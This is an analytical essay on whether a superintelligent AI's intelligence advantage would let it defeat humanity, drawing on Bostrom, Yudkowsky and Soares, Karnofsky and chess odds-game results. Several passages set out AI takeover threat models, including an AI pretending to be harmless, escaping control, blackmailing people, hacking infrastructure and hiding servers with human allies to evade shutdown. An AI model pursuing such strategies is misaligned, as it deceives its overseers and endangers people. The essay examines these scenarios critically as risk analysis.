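# Does an Intelligence Advantage Win in the Physical World?

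## The claim that greater intelligence wins in the physical world

In the debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), some writers claim that a system much more intelligent than humanity would defeat it in any serious conflict. The system would start as software on somebody's servers, while humanity would control the factories, laboratories, power stations and armies. These writers argue that the system's greater intelligence would overcome this disadvantage. Critics reply that slow experiments, scarce machines and organised resistance limit what any plan can achieve, however intelligent the planner.

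The claim is one step in a longer argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2016, first published in 2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats this step as a separate premise called "Superpower". Under this premise, an early superintelligence would be clever enough and physically able to take over anything on earth that it could use, people included. Other premises concern what such a system would want.

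Whether an AI would win a fight against humanity is a separate question from whether it would want one. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems "for some weird reason" coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks what would happen then. The answer matters even to people who find an AI rebellion implausible. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power artificial superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system escapes control.

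### The claim at full strength

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the claim in one of its strongest forms in 2022. He argued that a system with enough cognitive power and a channel of influence of moderate capacity would have no great trouble gaining overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. A channel of influence is any way for the system's outputs to affect the outside world, such as an internet connection. In his usual example, the system uses mail-order DNA and a duped laboratory helper to create self-replicating nanomachinery. He thought a system much smarter than people would probably need no channel beyond people reading what it writes. He did not expect a drawn-out war, because everyone might die within the same second.

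Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeat the claim in the chapter "We'd Lose" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that an AI would first pay or blackmail people to act for it, then gain leverage by hacking infrastructure, and finally control machinery and robots directly. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to forecast the details. They distinguish "hard calls", such as which strategy the system would use, from "easy calls", such as who ends up winning, and compare the easy calls to betting on a chess engine without knowing its moves. On the page *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* of the book's online supplement, they say that a superintelligence's exact inventions are difficult to predict, but that it is an easier call that its technology would come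 close to the limits of physics.

The book also makes an argument from numbers and speed, which is easily confused with the argument from greater intelligence. In its fictional scenario, a system comparable to a "moderately genius human" also wins, because it can copy itself almost at once, think faster than people and work around the clock, while a human adult takes some twenty years to produce. If this argument is right, humanity could lose to machines that are individually no smarter than its best scientists. That loss would be little evidence of what greater intelligence can do for an agent that is short of numbers and equipment.

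A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the book does not settle whether a hostile AI would succeed. The reviewer lists two other unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

### What intelligence and power mean

Intelligence here means skill at finding true answers and good plans. Power means the ability to bring about what one wants despite opposition. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. These definitions leave open whether a superintelligence would have power, which is the question in dispute.

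Yudkowsky and Soares use a broader definition. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is expecting what actually happens, and they score it by the logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to the true outcome. If the sky turns out blue, an agent that gave that outcome 80 per cent scores about −0.22, and one that gave it 20 per cent scores about −1.61. Steering is bringing the world to a chosen state. It has no single right goal, since two equally able generals may want opposite things. Their example of a good steerer is the chess engine Stockfish, which brings the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. Anything that does these jobs counts as intelligent, whatever goes on inside it, because they chose to apply the word to capabilities, as they explain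 in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*

Defining intelligence as the ability to steer the world toward one's goals is sensible for many purposes, but it causes trouble here because judging that ability by where the world ends up already includes success. Suppose a gifted general with a thousand soldiers loses to a mediocre one with a hundred thousand. Judged by the outcome, the mediocre general steered better, so he counts as the more intelligent of the two. Whoever wins a battle, the winner counts as more intelligent. The claim that greater intelligence wins is then true by definition, and it gives no reason to expect that a system that excels at mathematics, programming and biology would beat a world full of opponents.

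The definition can be repaired by comparing agents that start with equal resources. The gifted general then counts as more intelligent because she would win with an equal army. This gives the definition content again, but only for equal starts, and the disputed case is an agent that starts with far less than its opponent. How much skill can make up for a given shortage of resources is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't object to other definitions, and their case that an AI would win has to depend on the independent reasons they give for it.

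Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" sits between intelligence and power. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives the six:

- intelligence amplification, or improving its own mind
- strategizing, for distant goals and against opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research, including research for military force
- economic productivity

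Bostrom counts a system as having a superpower, such as research, only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of global civilisation in that area. This is a much higher bar than superintelligence, which compares the system with individual people. A machine could outthink any living chemist and still produce less chemistry than all of them together with their laboratories. The step from superintelligence to superpowers is therefore also an inference, and it needs support, such as vast numbers of copies or rapid self-improvement. Economic productivity also depends on materials and machines, so an agent with that superpower already has a good deal of power in the ordinary sense.

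Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one party dominate all others. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An agent that destroyed civilisation and did not survive would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, but the people it killed would still have lost. Karnofsky's test for defeat covers this case, since he asks only whether humans "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

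### The links of the claim

Between a clever system and a beaten humanity lie at least five links, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. The agent finds a winning plan. Such a plan has to exist from where the agent stands, and the agent has to find it in the time it has.
2. It has, or learns, the facts that the plan needs. If nobody has yet measured how some molecule behaves, thinking may narrow the possibilities, but someone may still have to run the test. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that physical experiments would take an AI some time, and expect them to be little hindrance overall.
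3. It gains means of physical action, that is, the people, machines and institutions through which an agent without a body can change the world. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* Yudkowsky and Soares name hired, tricked or willing helpers, robots, and perhaps just a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.
4. It stays unnoticed until opposition comes too late, or becomes unstoppable before anyone acts. Karnofsky grants that the possibility of switching off servers would make life harder for hostile AIs. He thinks a large population of them would probably get round it, for example by running on property that human allies hold in their own names.
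5. It outlasts resistance. Once people understand what is happening they can cut power, destroy hardware and change their habits, and the agent has to keep its own machines running throughout.

Bostrom's takeover scenario, as Grace summarizes it, divides the same process into phases. The AI first improves itself, then prepares covertly by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be harmless and escaping control if it needs to. It then acts openly, perhaps beginning by killing humans so that no opposition remains. In this scenario, the AI does most of what it needs to do in secret, and resistance barely begins. According to the supplement's page for *We’d Lose*, Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also focuses on particular steps, answering doubts about an AI stuck inside a computer, physically impossible technology, and the time needed for a decisive technological lead.

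The probability of winning by any one route is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each factor is the probability that one link holds given that the earlier links have held. As an invented example, the probabilities might be 0.8 for finding the plan, 0.7 for having the facts, 0.7 for having the means, 0.6 for staying unnoticed or unstoppable, and 0.5 for outlasting resistance. Each link then has at least an even chance of holding, but the probability of winning by that route is only about 0.12.

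But an agent may have more than one route, such as engineered disease, the capture of automated weapons, or slow economic takeover. If five routes each had a 12 per cent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵, or about 47 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this reasoning when they stress how many channels an AI has into the physical world, since blocking one channel does little if the others stay open.

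The result depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. If outlasting resistance is a single hurdle common to all five routes, because the same governments would respond in the same way to each, the invented numbers give about 37 per cent, and no number of extra routes could raise the total above 50 per cent. Exposure on one route might also close the others by alerting defenders. But dependence between hurdles can help the agent. A good plan already allows for discovery and counter-attack, so a system that gets past the first hurdle is more likely to get past the last ones. Estimating each hurdle without considering what earlier successes imply about the agent will therefore give too low a figure.

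pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes to examine concrete pathways one at a time, asking of each how plausible it is and whether it uses technology that most people think feasible, such as drones, or needs breakthroughs such as nanotechnology. This would put better numbers on the separate routes. How far the routes stand or fall together would need an estimate of its own.

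### Three strengths of the claim

Writers who seem to disagree about whether intelligence wins are often defending claims of different strength. Few people reject the mildest claim, that an intelligence advantage helps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine" whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work and greatly speed up science and the economy, but not to produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over all others. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted by Grace, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size and complexity separated humans from other animals and made them dominant. Davis answers that the much larger increase before it had no such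 effect. This is evidence against power rising smoothly with intelligence, but it does not show that the next increase would yield little, since power may again rise sharply.

A stronger claim is that the more capable side usually wins, or would probably win under stated conditions. Bostrom and Karnofsky both make roughly this claim. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence "could become extremely powerful", possibly beyond human control. Karnofsky's main argument assumes only human-level ability. He supposes that the first such system takes far more computing power to train than to run, and calculates that the computing power used in training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He thinks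 the copies could overpower civilisation if they coordinated and had money to buy more hardware. This argument relies mainly on population and resources. It also assumes that humans build hardware on that scale or that the AIs acquire it.

In the discussion under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

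Amadori and colleagues also describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over its rivals. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly" have enough power to seize control from forces without it. The winner is typically a state, which already has laboratories, factories and soldiers and does not need to hide from its own police. A reader could accept the doctrine and still doubt that an AI system acting alone from a rented server would do as well.

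Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strongest version of the claim, that a system with a large enough advantage in intelligence would almost certainly win from practically any starting position. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. That estimate covers the whole argument, including whether anyone builds such a system and what goals it would have. Because the whole argument cannot be more probable than any one of its steps, anyone who reaches 90% this way must put the chance of physical victory, given the earlier steps, at 90% or more. One realistic starting position from which a superintelligence would probably lose would refute the strongest version, but not the claim that such a system usually wins.

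## Predicting that a stronger player wins without predicting how

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would win, though they decline to forecast its strategy. This kind of confidence is clearly reasonable in chess, where an amateur playing a strong engine knows that she will lose even though she doesn't know what it will play next.

### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure playing strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Árpád Élo. As ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* explains, the system predicts results from the players' ratings, then raises the rating of anyone who does better than predicted and lowers the rating of anyone who does worse. The prediction is an expected score:

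E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_own) / 400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, so E is the average number of points per game. For a player rated 400 points above her opponent, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Because draws add to the score, E is not exactly the probability of winning. A player who wins 82 games out of 100 and draws 18 averages 0.91 points per game, and so does one who wins 91 and loses 9.

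The formula also implies that E/(1 − E) = 10^(gap/400), where the gap is the player's lead in rating points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at 800. For an amateur rated 1100 against an engine rated 3549, the gap is 2,449 points and the exponent is about 6.12, so the amateur can expect about one point in 1.3 million games.

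That figure is much less certain than it looks. Ratings are calculated from games between players who meet, but engines mostly play rated games against other engines, and people against other people, so a rating of 2500 may not mean the same strength on both lists. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged, but it would cut the amateur's expected score to less than a third of its current value. The formula also assumes that the tenfold steps continue all the way up, and nobody has played the millions of games needed to check this. At such a gap, the amateur's best chance of scoring a point is probably a software crash.

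None of this makes the winner uncertain, and pooling human thought would probably not change the result. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a match, never actually played, in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying any human games. The author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one.

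### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author would have to come up with the smarter character's ideas. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with Vinge's account of this rejection.

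A companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, gives the general rule that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If an amateur could predict every move Deep Blue would make, she could play those moves against Kasparov and be as strong as Deep Blue. Since she is not that strong, she cannot predict all its moves.

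A commenter on the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict every move. This is true in principle, but that person would also play as well as Deep Blue, only far too slowly to finish a game. The rule should therefore be that the weaker player cannot predict all the stronger player's moves in the time available.

A stronger player's moves are still partly predictable. When a player has only one legal move, anyone can predict it. In other positions, an observer can assign sensible probabilities to the possible moves. In *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes a model that takes the player's skill into account and sets odds on each legal move, much as a bookmaker sets odds on horses. Regan uses the model to test for cheating.

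Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure which moves a smarter agent will make but confident of the result. As the agent gets stronger, the observer becomes less sure of the moves and more sure of the result. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win.

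### RandomBlue and the meaning of a surprise

A thought experiment in the Arbital entry shows that beliefs about how a game will end don't follow from beliefs about the moves. An amateur plays Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal option. Her probabilities can be well calibrated even if she knows almost nothing. If there are 20 legal moves and she gives each one 5 per cent, the moves she rates at 5 per cent will be played 5 per cent of the time.

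She then plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. On any single turn, she has the same expectations about both opponents' moves. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose, for illustration, that on every turn the amateur gives a fifth of her probability to blunders because she can't tell them from good moves. Deep Blue avoids these blunders. RandomBlue plays one every five turns on average, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. The amateur's probabilities reflect her ignorance of which moves are good, and RandomBlue blunders because it picks its moves at random according to those probabilities.

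An unexpected move that looks bad should also lower the amateur's hopes if Deep Blue plays it and raise them if RandomBlue does. Deep Blue estimates how good each option is and plays the best. Suppose the amateur thinks that move A would give Deep Blue a 70 per cent chance of winning, while move Z, which seems to throw away a rook, would give it 20 per cent. If Deep Blue plays Z, it must have rated Z above every other legal move. She may have overrated all the others, but it is more likely that Z is very good for a reason she has missed, so she should now expect the game to go worse for her than she did before. If RandomBlue plays Z, the choice is no evidence about how good Z is, so she can go on believing that her opponent has thrown away a rook.

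Some good moves are surprising. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes a position in which White begins by leaving both rooks undefended. Black captures one, White sacrifices the other with a slow queen move, and White's remaining queen and bishop then have an unstoppable attack. A surprising move may also be good only against a particular opponent. According to *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, when the chess engine Leela starts a game with pieces missing, it plays objectively bad moves that work.

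### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

Yudkowsky described an earlier version of RandomBlue in *Expected Creative Surprises*, a blog post of 24 October 2008. In that version, the strong player is Kasparov, and the random player picks its moves at random from Yudkowsky's guesses about what Kasparov would play. Yudkowsky wrote that the random player would sometimes make terrible moves that Kasparov never would, such as opening the game by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares.

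Several commenters replied that if Yudkowsky was sure Kasparov would never play the opening move in his example, he should have given it a probability of zero, and then the random player would never play it either. They were right about the example, because even an amateur can judge some opening moves. The thought experiment still works in the middle of a game, where an amateur cannot tell which moves Kasparov would never consider.

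Another commenter suggested drawing the random moves from Kasparov's own guesses about what he would play. The commenter thought this player would be extremely strong and would crush both Yudkowsky and the version based on Yudkowsky's guesses. If Kasparov could solve chess completely, his random copy would play exactly as well as he did. So the gap between the original and the random copy depends on how much the person supplying the probabilities fails to see of each move's consequences.

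The most useful objection was that bad opponents can be unpredictable too. Someone playing against a machine that picks legal moves at random can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will lose, and each absurd move makes this more certain. Surprise therefore strengthens whatever one already believed about the opponent, and can't show by itself that the opponent is stronger. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI might be unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recounts that when Deep Blue declined a decisive short-term advantage in 1997, Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger". How such a choice is interpreted depends heavily on prior belief about the player, and from a beginner it would have looked like a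 missed opportunity.

The next day Yudkowsky published *Belief in Intelligence*, about what someone predicts when they believe that a player is strong. He imagined Kasparov facing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so his guess for either man's move was the best move he could find himself. Believing that Kasparov was better didn't change these guesses. It only raised the probability he gave to the game ending in one of the vast number of positions that are wins for Kasparov, so a loss for Kasparov would count against the belief.

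Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict this, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

Commenters doubted that this kind of prediction is special. One pointed out that nobody can predict a pinball's every bounce, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Another replied that someone who knew the probability of each bounce could calculate that the ball ends up at the bottom, whereas knowing the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves is not enough to predict his win, as the example of the random player shows.

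Another comparison was with a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can predict when the heating will switch on. The commenter saw no mystery in this, because the thermostat turns the heating on and off as needed to hold that temperature. But the commenter said that we hardly know how Kasparov chooses his moves, and that we predict he will win because his record shows he can.

### When the inference holds

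On the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument from Stockfish to AI in general. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. This inference is sound in chess because we know the player's goal, the player has a record of wins, and the game leaves room to play better than the opponent. A first conflict with a superintelligence would only partly meet these conditions.

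The rules of chess define the players' goal, and the question here assumes that the superintelligence's goal is to defeat humanity. Without that assumption, an observer could still predict something. In an example from Arbital, an engineer looking at an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could recognise that it gathers and distributes energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Similarly, one might expect a superintelligence to acquire energy and materials whatever its final aim. But this is a weaker prediction than victory over humanity, since a system could gather a great deal of energy and still lose a war.

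The lack of a track record is a more serious problem. People trust Stockfish to win because it has repeatedly beaten strong players, but a first conflict has no such record. Knowing how a system was built is a poor substitute. Its designers may know that it was built to win, but so were many programs that lost. *Chess and Informatics* records that the chess master David Levy bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, although the program won one game, the first that any computer had won against a master.

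Past success in mathematics, programming or persuasion would be some evidence of how a system would do in a physical conflict. How strong that evidence is depends on how far the same skills decide such a conflict, which is in dispute. People have always been able to shut down a misbehaving program, but that is evidence only about the programs they have met so far. A winning record can stop being a good guide when the opponent changes. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985. He beat all of them, but twelve years later he lost to Deep Blue by 3.5 to 2.5.

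How much room there is to play better depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the right replies can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Arbital makes an exception for domains that are extremely simple and sufficiently closed, since superhuman play is impossible where people already know the best play. The physical world as a whole is not such a domain, but parts of it limit what thinking can achieve. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaotic systems impose such a limit, because most predictions about their future cannot be made reliable.

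How much room a stronger player has to use its skill also depends on the position. A chess player left with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, and Stockfish in that position would not beat a careful beginner who still had a queen. Ratings don't reflect this because every rated game starts from a nearly equal position. Yudkowsky's airport example leaves it out too. His friend needs a car, but Yudkowsky doesn't list the car among the things he has to believe about the friend, because the friend obviously has one. It is unclear whether a superintelligence that starts as software on someone else's servers would have the resources it needs to carry out its plans.

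The chess argument therefore refutes one common objection, that we shouldn't believe a prediction of defeat until someone describes the winning plan. If we had good independent reasons to expect the system to win, our inability to think of its plan would not be a reason to doubt them. But the argument does not provide those reasons. In chess they come from thousands of past games, but a first conflict has no such record, so they have to come from evidence about plans, facts, machines and resistance.

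### Winning without perfect play

The fact that AI systems are still worse than people at some tasks does not prove that they could not defeat humanity, although critics sometimes argue that it does. Stockfish, a chess engine, beats the best human players despite having weaknesses of this kind. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that beginners understand and Stockfish misjudges. In these positions, called fortresses, the weaker side has a defence that its opponent cannot break, even with extra pieces. In the post's example, White is well ahead in material, but Black can ignore White's offers of a rook and move the king back and forth for ever.

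A person quickly sees that this is a draw. Stockfish relies on searching many moves ahead, and at each step White still has more pieces, so it evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. The evaluation changes to a draw only when someone plays out enough moves for the search to reach the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela, which relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better in these positions.

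The same engine is rated about 3700, while the human record, held by Magnus Carlsen, is 2882. The Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score roughly one point in every 112 games against the engine, and the post's author expects that the point would almost certainly come from two draws. A commenter explained that the weakness persists because every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of test games in which the engine plays itself. Fortresses are rare, and detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The developers select for winning games, and an engine can win nearly all its games while being wrong about positions that rarely occur.

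The author expects the same of AI in general. The author thinks a system that beat people at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines, would be quite capable of taking over the world. This is plausible because skill at those puzzles seems unlikely to decide a war. It would be less plausible if the weakness came up at every stage of a conflict, as poor judgement about how physical equipment behaves would. Whether a weakness matters depends on how often it comes up and whether the opponent can force it to. Human chess players know about fortresses, for example, but they rarely survive long enough against Stockfish to build one.

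## How large a material handicap skill can overcome

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving odds, meaning the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Because the players can choose which pieces to remove, odds games roughly measure how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, describes his games against Stockfish 14 at various odds. He was rated about 1100, so he had practically no chance with equal armies. He was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles had argued that the details of such a fight were not worth discussing because the amateur would lose anyway.

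When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90 per cent of the time. He lost only one of ten games, after blundering his own queen. When it started without its two bishops, he won two of four games and put his win rate at about 50 per cent. When it started without a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a win rate of about 2 per cent. He also played a few games in which it started without a knight, and lost them all. These samples are small, especially for the two bishops, but the difference between 2 and 90 per cent is too large to be luck.

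Against Stockfish playing without its queen, titotal tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so a full army is worth 39. Stockfish started with 30 points, which gave titotal 30 per cent more material. If each side then lost both bishops and both knights, he would have 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more. Each even exchange increases his percentage advantage and leaves the engine fewer pieces to set traps with.

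On this count a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, so the fall from 50 per cent to 2 per cent needs explaining. titotal attributes it to the rook's starting place, shut in a corner, where it usually becomes useful only near the end of the game. During the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time his extra rook came into play, the engine had usually won back most of his lead. Later estimates by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has worked on chess engines for many years, support him. From a large number of odds games, Kaufman estimates that in the starting position a rook is worth about 4 and a bishop about 3.5, which makes two bishops worth about 3 points more than a rook.

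titotal concluded that a resource lead can always become too large for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, he wrote, it might have a huge lead in intelligence while humanity had a huge lead in resources. He did not claim to know who would win such a conflict, only that the AI's victory was not obvious.

### Engines that practised with pieces missing

Readers objected that Stockfish had never trained for this kind of game. In test games against itself it would hardly ever lose a queen in the opening, so those games would have done little to improve its play without one. One reply was that Stockfish constantly evaluates lopsided positions during its search, if only to avoid them. But an engine can correctly evaluate a position as losing and still be bad at finding moves that make the game difficult for a weak opponent.

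Kaufman's experience as a teacher suggests that the objection is right. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says that at a rating of about 2400 he could give knight odds to a player rated about 1800 and expect an even result. He thinks an 1800 could probably do the same for a 1400, and a 1400 for an 1100. Together, these steps imply that a 2400 player could give an 1100 player about three knights and expect an even result. Three knights are worth 9 points of material, the nominal value of a queen. Adding handicaps this way is crude, but Stockfish, which is more than 1,000 rating points stronger than Kaufman, scored only about 10 per cent against an 1100 player at queen odds. A human master who knows which traps amateurs fall into might well have done better.

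Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how a group of volunteers adapted the engine Leela to play at odds, starting in late 2023. At first they used only a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume that its opponent is weaker. Later they trained neural networks for particular handicaps on between 100,000 and 500,000 games each, in which a Leela network with a piece missing played against a network that imitated human players. The odds network learned both how to play its own side and which moves people tend to miss. In February 2025 the group added a search method that keeps assuming human-like replies as the engine looks further ahead.

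The bots also avoid the exchanges that titotal's strategy depended on. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Kaufman says that these bots are far better than any normal engine at playing with a material handicap against programs trained on human games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds between a network trained for odds games and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes for each player and 10 seconds added per move. The network scored 83 per cent, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best earlier result against grandmasters at that speed was 33 per cent, by the engine Komodo Dragon, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. If the grandmasters were equally strong, this is an improvement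 of about 400 Elo points.

At queen odds the improvement was larger. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, put the first queen-odds bot, which used contempt but no specialised network, at about 1800 on the rapid rating list of Lichess, a free chess site. titotal's rating on that list was 1600, so he could have expected to score about 24 per cent against it. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports that in March and April 2025 a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to score half the points if Leela had White, or 2607 if it had Black. Those games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move.

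Part of this rise comes from the faster games. The early knight-odds bot performed about 200 points better at blitz than at rapid, and if the same was true at queen odds, roughly 700 points of the rise came from better play. The gap between White and Black also comes partly from training. Moving first is worth about 100 points at odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), but the gap was 160, and Kaufman notes that the group had trained this network only for White.

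### Results against the strongest players

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played the bots at three different odds in 2025. At queen odds he drew a match of only five bullet games, with about a minute per player in each. At knight odds, with three minutes plus two seconds per move, he won the first game but lost 13 of the other 15, losing the match 14 to 2. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was better than his peers had managed. Before the match, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

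Nakamura then played at rook odds with the same time limit and lost 9.5 to 4.5, although he had White in eight of the fourteen games. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The bot was running on a faster computer by then, which Kaufman thinks helped only a little.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player who could beat a Leela bot that gives up its queen in return for the opponent's knight. A player had to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At first, each side had three minutes per game, with no added time. Several International Masters (the title below grandmaster) and one grandmaster tried on the first day. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86 per cent, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move.

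Players with these titles then played more than 400 games at the slower limit, and only Jeffery Xiong finished with a winning score. Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Felix Xie had the next best result, losing 32 to 25. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot had helped him, so practice at the unequal game improved the human side too.

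Defeating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. It often steered the game into blocked positions where its opponent could see no way to win without giving material back. This bot had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds.

A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, at odds of two knights and again with three minutes per player. Kaufman considered this a slightly larger handicap and expected that only someone of about Xiong's strength would win the prize. International Master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten the two-knight bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move, although he had failed against the queen-for-knight bot at the same time control.

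### Why extra time favours the larger army

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Christopher Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, doubts that fast games prove anything. He argues that people make silly oversights at such speeds and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. In the same discussion, Kaufman accepts that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He adds that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

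A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 provided some of the evidence Whittington wanted. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games at rook odds in which the human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Against players with an average rating of 2166, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It therefore scored 71 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a rating of 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. In blitz games at the same odds against top-50 grandmasters, Leela had performed at 2909, about 600 points higher. The usual estimate of the difference between blitz and slow play is about 500 points, so time seems to matter somewhat more at odds than in ordinary chess.

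Extra time helps the side with more material because that side is already winning and only has to avoid mistakes, which people make less often when they can think for longer. Leela can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, no one won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, measured by comparing the player's moves with Stockfish's, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

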